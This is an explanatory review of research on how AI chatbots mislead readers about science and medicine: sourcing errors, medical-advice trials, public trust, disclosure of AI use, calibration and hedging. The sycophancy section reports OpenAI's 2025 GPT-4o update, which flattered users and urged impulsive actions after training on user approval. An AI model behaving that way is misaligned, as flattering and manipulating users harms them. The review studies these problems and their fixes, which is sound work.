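An AI answer can link to a sound paper that doesn't support the sentence it accompanies. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes a test in which medical answers with valid links weren't always fully supported by their sources, even when the model had retrieved those sources before answering. Checking support takes much more effort than clicking a link, because the reader has to find the relevant passage and understand it.

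The same problem affects AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an analysis of 4,326 searches by the start-up Oumi for the *New York Times*. The answers were correct 85% of the time when Google used Gemini 2 and 91% of the time with Gemini 3. Among correct answers, however, the share that readers couldn't fully verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell:

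- Gemini 2: 0.85 × 0.63 = 54%
- Gemini 3: 0.91 × 0.44 = 40%

Readers were more likely to get a correct answer but less likely to be able to confirm it. Google says Oumi's analysis has "serious holes". Oumi used AI models to judge both correctness and support, though it adjusted its estimates using a sample that people had checked. It also judged support sentence by sentence, so an answer could fail because of one unsupported minor detail.

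Oumi estimates that Google's AI Overviews produce tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, according to the Miami Herald. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make 51 million of those answers wrong. But not every search produces an AI Overview, so the true number must be lower.

### What the news study can say about science

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of how AI assistants source their answers about news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in 14 languages in the summer of 2025. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included claims credited to a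 broadcaster that had never made them. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other assistants were all below 25%.

The BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers to its questions in an earlier round, and that figure fell to 37% in the new study, according to ASIS International. The chatbots were already improving, and these results are now more than a year old.

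The 45% figure comes from questions about news and current affairs, with answers judged by journalists according to the standards of their profession, so it isn't an error rate for scientific answers. Some errors should be rarer in scientific answers because established science changes more slowly than the news. But scientific claims depend on details such as dose and sample size, and a journalist might not notice if those were wrong. The sourcing failures are more likely to occur in scientific answers too, because a model can misattribute a claim to a paper as easily as to a broadcaster.

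### Medical questions and where the conversation fails

The errors described so far are in what models write. In an experiment on medical advice, the models could produce the right answers, but the people using the models often didn't reach them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

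| Who or what named at least one relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 95% |
| Models, at some point while talking to a participant | 69% |
| Participants' final answers after using a model | under 35% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot, which implies that it succeeded in at most 48% of cases. All the groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, with no clear difference between them. The models alone chose correctly 56% of the time, and they were much better at naming conditions than at judging their urgency.

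The table shows two separate losses. The first came from what people told the chatbot. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully say. A doctor would ask about the missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

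The second loss was larger. Participants received an average of 2.2 suggested conditions per conversation from the models, and only 34% of those were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so participants chose barely better than someone picking at random from the model's suggestions. People show the same weakness when they try to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading them.

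The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Because Bean and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, their study is good evidence that these chatbots left people with less accurate ideas about a diagnosis than their usual sources would have. But the participants weren't ill, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully or take more care over the answer. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones might ask better questions and recommend one course of action more clearly. Better medical knowledge alone wouldn't fix the problem, since these models could already identify the conditions.

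Most medical tests of models can't show how well people do when they consult one. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that these tests usually supply cases that someone has already put into words. Simulated patients aren't a good substitute for real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with a language model, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and its results for each scenario didn't predict how the participants had done.

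A more recent test suggests that advice on urgency is still a weak point. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home. In borderline cases, it was more likely to change its advice, usually becoming less cautious, when the description included relatives who played down the symptoms. The test used written cases without real users, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests also affects the failure rate, so the figures may not match what patients experience.

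### What readers gain

A chatbot can explain a paper in simpler words, translate it into the reader's language, and answer questions that no article addresses. A person with an unusual combination of illnesses may never find an article that covers it, but they can ask a chatbot about their own case and follow up on anything they don't understand. According to Kikuchi and colleagues, 20% of American adults use chatbots to help understand lab results, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 18% to ask about things they are uncomfortable discussing. PBS reports signs that some Americans turn to AI because they struggle to get medical care. Without a chatbot, they might search the web or get no advice.

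Well-designed systems can also summarise research very well. Experts preferred summaries by OpenScholar, a system built to review scientific literature, to those by PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, and each one cost less than a penny to produce, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts at extracting evidence from individual biomedical papers. The larger models rarely fabricated anything when given strict instructions. They were less reliable at criticising a study's methods and noticing contradictions, the skills that matter most when deciding how far to believe a result.

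We can't infer what ordinary readers learn from experts' preferences. A short, plain summary could help people remember a study's main result while making them less aware of its limits, so a good comprehension test should cover both. For the hay fever trial, researchers could ask whether the spray worked and whether the trial included children. They could compare people who read an AI summary with people who read the abstract, a news story or nothing, since a reader who gives up on a difficult abstract learns neither answer.

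All summaries leave things out. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that what matters is whether readers can recover the missing context. They want AI tools for scientific literature to report how much information a summary has removed and how easily readers can recover it. The one-line summary of the hay fever trial would be much less misleading if it linked to the sentence in the abstract that mentions 120 adults with mild symptoms.

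## Trust in scientists when AI takes part in their work

Someone who reads an AI summary of the hay fever trial relies on the researchers to have run the trial honestly and well, on science as an institution (its journals, reviewers, universities and funders) to catch the mistakes the researchers missed, and on the AI to report the result accurately. People can trust one of these without trusting the others. A patient might trust the doctors who ran a trial but have a low opinion of medical journals, or believe a chatbot's account of a study but distrust the people who did it.

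More trust is an improvement only if it goes to sources that deserve it. Suppose 90% of one laboratory's findings hold up when other scientists repeat the work, but only 40% of another's do. A campaign that made the public trust both laboratories more would also make people surer of the second one's false findings. Most experiments on trust in scientists measure only whether it rose or fell, so we have to ask separately whether the change brought trust closer to matching the scientists' reliability.

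### How much people trust scientists

A survey across 68 countries found moderately high trust in scientists, according to a genetics paper, *Imputing Parental Genotypes Through Mendelian Imputation*. In the survey, 57% of people thought most scientists were honest, 11% thought they were dishonest, and 42% thought scientists paid attention to others' views. Writers on AI are often more pessimistic and assume that trust in science is already collapsing. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), for example, says that failed replications, retractions and doubts about experts have eroded it over the past decade. One survey can't show whether trust is rising or falling, but the survey's figures don't suggest that the public has given up on science.

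*Below the Surface* (2026) argues that losses of trust in scientists are concentrated in particular subjects, often because a finding has become a party-political issue. Scientists and their universities cause some of the damage themselves. The paper cites a study of 462 university press releases about biomedical research, in which a third or more exaggerated causal claims, health advice or relevance to humans. News stories repeated most of these exaggerations.

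People are warier of research that involves AI. *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research* reports a representative survey of 1,465 people in the UK. While 77% supported public funding for science, only 42% supported it for research that used generative AI. A minority, between 34% and 40%, said they would trust the science and the scientists less. Support for funding dropped most among scientifically literate, younger, liberal and female respondents, so ignorance of science doesn't explain the drop well.

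In a separate American panel, people viewed "AI scientists" more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) attributes this mainly to a belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. That worry concerns people who work on AI and may not extend to a biologist who uses a chatbot to tidy up an abstract.

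Trust in the AI itself is lower still, though many people use it anyway. *Man vs. machine* (Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 58% of people worldwide use AI at least semi-regularly, while 39% trust the information it generates.

### Simple writing and trust in the author

An early experiment suggested that AI could raise the public's opinion of scientists by making their work easier to read. *From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) examined 34,584 papers from the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors for a short "significance statement" for readers outside their field. These statements were only slightly simpler than the technical abstracts (0.31 SD on an index of common words, readability and informal style). Markowitz then gave GPT-4 a sample of 800 abstracts and much the same instructions that authors receive, and it produced statements 0.58 SD simpler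 than the authors' own.

In two experiments, Americans read some statements written by GPT-4 and some by human authors, and rated "the scientist who wrote this summary" from 1 to 7. The first experiment had 274 participants and five pairs of statements, and the second had 250 participants and 20 pairs.

| Average rating of the scientist | First experiment, GPT-4 text | First experiment, authors' text | Second experiment, GPT-4 text | Second experiment, authors' text |
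|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 4.70 | 4.42 | 4.71 | 4.64 |
| Credible | 4.72 | 4.47 | 4.81 | 4.73 |
| Intelligent | 5.00 | 5.15 | 5.07 | 5.24 |

The gain in trust was small in the first experiment, where the difference in text accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in ratings. In the second, the gain was a quarter of that size and could easily have been due to chance. Only the drop in perceived intelligence was clear in both experiments. Markowitz also chose the pairs of texts that differed most in their use of common words, so a typical AI summary would probably have less effect.

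These results concern simple writing more than AI. Markowitz didn't tell readers which statements GPT-4 had written, and they thought GPT-4's statements were more likely to be human than the researchers' own. Experts didn't check GPT-4's statements for accuracy, so we don't know whether the extra trust was deserved. An AI summary that leaves out a study's limitations might be easier to read but less reliable.

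The stronger result, about understanding, comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read GPT-4's version described the study more accurately in their own words. Two language models that weren't told which version each person had read graded the descriptions. Those who had read GPT-4's version also did better on a multiple-choice question, but that difference could have been due to chance.

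Studies with more expert readers haven't found the same benefit from simplicity. Keenan and colleagues asked 366 people in 11 countries, more than 80% of whom had at least a master's degree, to rate blog posts about food research written by researchers or ChatGPT. The AI posts were easier to read, but readers rated them slightly lower. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with machine-learning expertise compared three versions of research abstracts. They rated abstracts written by a person and edited by a model highest, including for trustworthiness, and those a model had written from the full paper lowest. The model was small (Llama 3.1 8B), so a leading model might have done better on its own.

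### What disclosure costs

Trust usually falls when people learn that someone used AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested this in 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in which professors, job applicants, designers, investment funds and others disclosed that they had used it. More than 5,000 people took part, according to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025). Students' trust fell by 16% when a professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust still fell when people were told that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use.

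In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) trace the trust penalty to three impressions. People who learn that AI was used see the work as less normal for the job, the worker as less committed, and the result as a less authentic reflection of the worker's judgement.

Scientists who acknowledged using AI were also trusted less, at least in 2023. Niszczota and Conway (2023), in *Judgments of research co-created by generative AI*, told 402 Americans about a senior researcher who had delegated part of a project to either a PhD student or a language model and acknowledged the help. When the researcher had used the model, people trusted them much less to oversee future projects (a difference of 0.80 SD). With an effect that large, the average rating in the student group would be higher than about 79% of the ratings in the model group. Trust was lower for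 every stage of research the study covered, from finding ideas to analysing results.

Some of that distrust may have been reasonable, since a PhD student with two years' experience was probably a safer choice than the ChatGPT of early 2023. Participants also expected the model's work to be less accurate, and those who expected less accuracy gave lower trust ratings (a correlation of 0.80). Niszczota and Conway suggest the loss of trust could shrink if people come to think better of the models' work.

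Other evidence shows that people react to the label alone. In Long, Oyewole and colleagues' *The Disclosure Dilemma*, 1,500 American adults saw four real social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about subjects such as strep throat and melanoma. As far as the researchers knew, no AI had written the posts, but some participants saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited them. Participants found the labeled posts less credible, although the labels did not change how reliable the posts were, and those who saw the disclosure up front retained 17% less of the accurate health information.

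Another group found out only after reading all four posts that AI had supposedly generated them. They had learned as much as people who saw no label, but they rated the CDC as less credible and less transparent than people who had known from the start did. Early disclosure also hurt the agency's credibility, but less.

A few studies found little or no penalty. Keenan and colleagues told readers, sometimes falsely, who had written each blog post. Readers rated the AI-written posts lower, but telling them about the AI almost cancelled out the difference. The disclosure also said that the authors had checked the text and took full responsibility for it. Long and colleagues cite an experiment on AI labels by Altay and Gilardi in which the penalty disappeared once people read that AI had only helped with a draft. Without that explanation, most people assumed that AI had done everything.

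These exceptions are hard to reconcile with Schilke and Reimann's finding that milder wording didn't help. The audience may matter, since Keenan and colleagues' readers worked with research and many had probably used AI themselves. Keenan and colleagues' evidence is also weak, because both the lower ratings and the benefit of disclosure passed only a 10% significance threshold, which is looser than the usual 5%. For the general public, a penalty is still the safer prediction.

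### The incentive to say nothing

Authors who use AI can disclose it and lose some trust, or hide it and risk losing more. Suppose disclosure costs an author 10 points of trust on a 0–100 scale and exposure costs 25. If p is the chance of exposure, hiding costs 25p points on average, so it costs less than disclosure whenever

p < 10 / 25 = 40%.

The numbers are invented, but the real chance of exposure may well be low. Akpinar and colleagues' expert readers felt confident about their guesses but couldn't reliably tell which abstracts involved a model. Long and colleagues' participants didn't suspect AI when nobody mentioned it. An author who cares only about their own reputation may therefore have good reason to keep quiet about using AI. The calculation leaves out the damage that a scandal about hidden AI use could also do to trust in honest colleagues and in the journal that published the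 work.

Akpinar and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 81% of 816 academic authors had used language models somewhere in their work. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites another survey, of 777 researchers, which suggests that many don't mention their use because they decide for themselves that it was appropriate or consider it too normal to report. The British public may not agree, given how far support for funding research fell when it involved AI.

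Conferences are trying to make disclosure routine. FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, banned AI-written text from its 2026 papers. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announces that authors may use it in 2027 if they disclose it and remain fully responsible for the work. Another conference, STOC, suggests in *Explaining the New Policies* that every paper include a paragraph on AI use, even if the authors used none.

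If every paper has a paragraph disclosing AI use, having one no longer singles anyone out, although its content still might. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust even when disclosure was mandatory. They think this effect could fade as AI use becomes normal, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

### Illusions of understanding

The public's trust also depends on whether scientists understand their own work. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist Molly Crockett argue that AI can make scientists overestimate how much they understand. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, reviewed the ways scientists hope to use AI, such as searching the literature, standing in for human participants, analysing complex data and judging other people's work. They describe three illusions that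 could follow:

- **Explanatory depth.** Scientists mistake the AI's knowledge for their own. A biologist whose model predicts which drugs will bind to a protein might feel that they know why the drugs bind.
- **Exploratory breadth.** Scientists believe they are considering every testable idea when they are considering only those that AI can help to test. Psychologists who replace participants with a language model, for instance, may neglect behaviour that the model can't imitate.
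- **Objectivity.** Scientists treat the AI as having no point of view, or as representing everyone's, although its training data and its developers favour some views over others.

Messeri and Crockett think these illusions would make it harder to notice a "scientific monoculture", in which a few methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the rest. Such a field would be less inventive, and one flaw in a popular method could affect many studies. They warn of a period in which scientists "produce more but understand less".

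The article argues that these illusions are a risk, but it doesn't measure how often scientists have them. One objection is that scientists already depend on things they don't fully understand, including statistical software, complicated instruments and colleagues from other fields. This dependence doesn't harm their beliefs as long as they know the limits of their understanding. The argument therefore needs evidence that AI makes people misjudge those limits more than a colleague or an instrument would. A colleague can say which parts of an analysis they are unsure about, whereas models often give doubtful answers in confident language.

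AI might also improve understanding. A scientist can ask a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar method as many times as they like, and Markowitz's readers described research more accurately after reading the AI's simpler version. Human scientists' objectivity is limited by their own biases and fashions. Crockett answers in a Yale press release, *Doing more but learning less* (2024), that science has made progress by including people with different perspectives, and that replacing those people with AI tools would undo some of that progress.

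The closest experimental evidence is Shaw and Nave's work on puzzles, in which people with a chatbot gained more confidence than accuracy. A direct test on scientists would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly give some scientists an AI assistant for analysing an unfamiliar dataset, ask all of them to rate how well they understood the results, and then test their understanding without the assistant. If Messeri and Crockett are right, the scientists who had the assistant should overestimate their understanding more than the others do.

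### More papers on a narrower range of topics

Publication records offer some evidence that research narrows as scientists adopt AI. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%, and scientists' engagement with each other's work fell by 22%.

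Hao and colleagues got these figures by using a language model to identify research involving AI among 41.3 million papers. Against expert labels, the model scored 0.875 on a measure that combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers it found. If those two shares were equal, about one in eight flagged papers would be a mistake, and the model would miss about one in eight AI papers. The papers searched covered six scientific disciplines from 1980 to 2025, as Physics World reports, so much of the AI in them must be older machine learning, and the results may not describe how chatbots affect research.

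The individual gains probably overstate AI's effect on a scientist's career. Scientists who adopt new tools early may also be more ambitious, better funded or part of larger teams, and might have published more anyway. The narrowing is harder to explain this way, but AI still might not be the cause, because popular fields with plenty of data attract both researchers and AI tools.

A press article from the University of Chicago describes the result as "lonely crowds". Many papers gather around the same popular work but engage little with each other, so more of the research overlaps. Choosing a popular subject can be sensible for each scientist, because AI works best on subjects with plentiful data, and papers on those subjects are quicker to produce. The article suggests rewarding research in areas with little data, where AI currently offers less help.

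A loss of under 5% in the range of topics is small compared with a threefold difference in output, and science can benefit from concentrating on promising questions. The fall in engagement seems more worrying, because scientists correct each other's errors partly by building on and criticising each other's work. Neither figure shows an illusion of exploratory breadth, which would require scientists to believe that they were still covering the whole field.

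Faster writing also puts pressure on the people who check papers. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth quotes a comparison of using AI to speed up research with adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

### Authors who have to explain their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its peer review rules to cope with the papers that AI makes possible. Its committee says AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Such authors may be unable to answer basic questions when they present the work. The committee also expected more mediocre papers, and more papers overall than its members could properly discuss.

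For STOC 2027, each person may appear on at most five submissions. Papers are public and carry their authors' names, and authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Every paper needs a video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and authors may use AI to prepare slides, but a human author has to give the talk.

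Submissions to STOC roughly doubled in 2027 despite the cap. The conference received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665, slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee thought was a reasonable forecast. We can't tell from that count how many of the authors understood their papers, since experts who use AI well can also write more of them.

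The video rule addresses trust in the author separately from trust in the result. A mathematical proof can be correct even if the person who submitted it doesn't understand it, and other people or a computer can check it line by line. But an author who understands the proof can say why it matters, where the method might fail and what to try next. In most sciences the author's understanding matters even more, because readers can't check how researchers collected the data or which results they left out. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* similarly argues that patients and policymakers assume a published paper reflects the judgement of experts who understand it.

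A video is a fairly weak test of that understanding, because nobody can interrupt with a question and an author could rehearse a script that a model wrote. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This could penalise authors who understand their work well but are nervous speakers or are presenting in a second language. The rule still makes it harder to submit a paper that none of its authors can follow, and some authors may discover gaps in their understanding while preparing a half-hour explanation.

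The committee calls all these rules experiments, and it will tell authors its decisions in February 2027. To test whether the videos work, it could choose papers at random, ask their authors unscripted questions, and check whether reviewers' judgements of the videos had predicted the quality of the answers.

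## What limits belief distortion

The most direct way to limit belief distortion is to build models that make fewer mistakes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on models it released in August, GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than the previous default model on three sets of difficult prompts. But readers still can't tell which answers are wrong, and a good record can make a rare mistake more convincing, as feedback did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

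### Withholding doubtful answers

If a model's confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, it could withhold the wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) explains why good calibration isn't enough to achieve that separation.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. It is 90% confident in 50 of its answers, and 45 of those are right. It is 60% confident in the other 50, and 30 of those are right, so its calibration is perfect. If it withholds the 50 less confident answers, it avoids 20 of its 25 mistakes but also loses 30 of its 75 right answers, and it still gives five wrong answers with 90% confidence.

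Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of answers wrong and had a discrimination score of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% required discarding 52% of its right answers. With a score of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. Most of the published scores they reviewed fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

Some models may be able to avoid many wrong answers by declining to answer, while losing few right ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two small models on short factual questions without web access. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined about half the questions. But more than half of the answers it did give were wrong (26 / 48 = 54%), so the fact that it answered was a poor sign that the answer was right.

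### Saying "I'm not sure"

Yona and colleagues would rather have models answer and express uncertainty. They argue that a model should mark an answer as uncertain when it would probably give a different one if asked again. DeepSeek gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which would call for such a warning. The method can't detect a mistake that a model repeats every time, which only better knowledge can fix.

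They also propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. That definition could make a model look better even though its hedged errors still mislead readers who ignore the hedge. Whether hedging works therefore depends on how readers respond, which varies widely with the phrasing. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time for "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% for "I am certain it's". If readers reject nearly every hedged answer, they lose almost as many correct answers as they would if the model didn't answer.

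Hedges had a much smaller effect in an experiment cited in Microsoft's guidance for designers of AI systems. In 2023, 404 Americans answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For two groups, half of the engine's answers expressed doubt.

| | Same answer as the AI | Correct answer |
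|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, "There is uncertainty, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person wording had a clear effect. The researchers hedged answers at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. People probably did better because they relied less on a system that was wrong half the time. Random hedges could make people less accurate if the system were nearly always right. The experiment shows that people notice doubt, and Steyvers and colleagues' results show the benefit of expressing it about the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

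The people without AI did at least as well as any other group, perhaps because 93% of them searched the web, compared with only 19% of those who saw unhedged AI answers. Microsoft warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users.

### Reducing sycophancy

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

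The checks before release failed to catch the problem because they relied on users' approval, which had helped to cause it. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and released it. Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

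OpenAI scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. Early measurements in real conversations are more convincing, because the test may have resembled the training reward. In those conversations, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI's report on its August 2026 models includes no separate sycophancy score, so the public can't compare them with earlier models on the same scale.

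Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. It then trained newer models on invented relationship problems that included this kind of pressure, with another copy of Claude grading the replies. To test the new models, researchers gave them the opening of real conversations in which an older Claude had already been sycophantic. The lower rates reported for Opus 4.7 come from this test, so they measure how well the model recovers from earlier sycophancy, which Mehta and colleagues recommend testing. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

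Developers may also need to act earlier in training than the usual explanation implies. Zehr (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each major stage of training in three families of open models. After learning only from raw text and example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after training on human preferences. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models favour agreement on some questions and correction on others, since the two effects could largely cancel out. Cleaning up the preference data alone might therefore achieve little, but the GPT-5 results suggest that a later stage of training can still remove sycophancy created by an earlier one.

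Making models less agreeable can upset users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the strong attachments some users had formed to earlier models. OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that it felt too formal. In its announcement, quoted in a thread on its user forum called *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Outside tests of that claim would be useful, because Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher have reported that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

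*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing a model's tendency to agree with users can also stop it from changing its answer when it should. A good test would include both users who are right and users who are wrong.

### Training for more varied answers

Making a model more accurate may make its answers less varied. Yona and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that reducing a model's fabrications below a critical rate drastically reduces the variety of its output. This hardly matters for a question with one right answer, but it does for a request for research ideas, so developers could reward accuracy on the first kind of request and variety on the second. They would probably have to repeat unusual answers in the training examples, as Fortier and colleagues did with their unusual metaphor.

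### Sources, passages and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on explanations and sources that Blanchard and colleagues cite, and reported it in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 Americans eight hard factual questions with a fictional chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

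| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of people's accuracy on the two kinds of answer. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones.

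Including sources in a chatbot's answers reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Many AI answers include links that are dead or don't support the claim, and these should help readers less.

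Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put roughly half of them there. People accepted 69.7% of the contradictory answers and 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces could highlight contradictions. Readers need the help, since most accepted the contradictory answers. But the comparison rests on three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

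Showing readers the relevant passage saves them from searching for it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 Americans to check AI answers about three popular articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants could check each answer against the full article, three passages selected by a search program, or an explanation written by another AI.

| Checked against | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
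|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If people accept a share a of the right answers and w of the wrong ones, they accept 0.7a + 0.3w of all answers, and their accuracy is 0.7a + 0.3(1 − w). Subtracting the second from the first gives

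w = (accepted − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6.

For the AI explanations, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6 = 60%. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but there is a very large difference in how many errors people caught, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

The passages also made people reject more right answers, about 16%, compared with 2% for the explanations. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, they would judge about 95% of its answers correctly with explanations and 84% with passages. By the same calculation, passages would lead to more correct judgements only if the AI were wrong more than about a quarter of the time. Even below that rate, passages can be the better choice when believing a false answer does much more harm than doubting a true one, as with the dose of a medicine.

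People were more accurate with the full article than with the AI explanation when answers listed or summarised several points, but the format made no clear difference for simple facts. The explanations were also an especially risky kind, because the researchers had told the AI to justify each answer.

### Making people think first

An older idea is to delay the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice immediately. Others saw it only after choosing an ingredient themselves, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

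When the AI was wrong, people followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, and 48% of the time if they used one of three slower designs that forced them to think. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate advice, 27% with the slower designs and 49% with no AI. The slower designs therefore undid a little under half of the harm, but they made no difference to accuracy over all the questions. The three designs didn't differ clearly, so we can't attribute the benefit to making people commit to an answer first.

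People disliked the designs that protected them best, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. A chatbot company would have little commercial reason to use them for every question, but it could reserve them for questions about medicines or money, much as banks ask customers to confirm a large payment.

### Warnings and labels

General warnings have not worked well. They didn't stop biased writing assistants from shifting opinions, and Chandra and colleagues' simulation suggests that even ideal reasoners who know about sycophancy remain slightly vulnerable to it. Help with a specific claim has worked better, whether through a button that checked the evidence, feedback on each answer or a point-by-point rebuttal.

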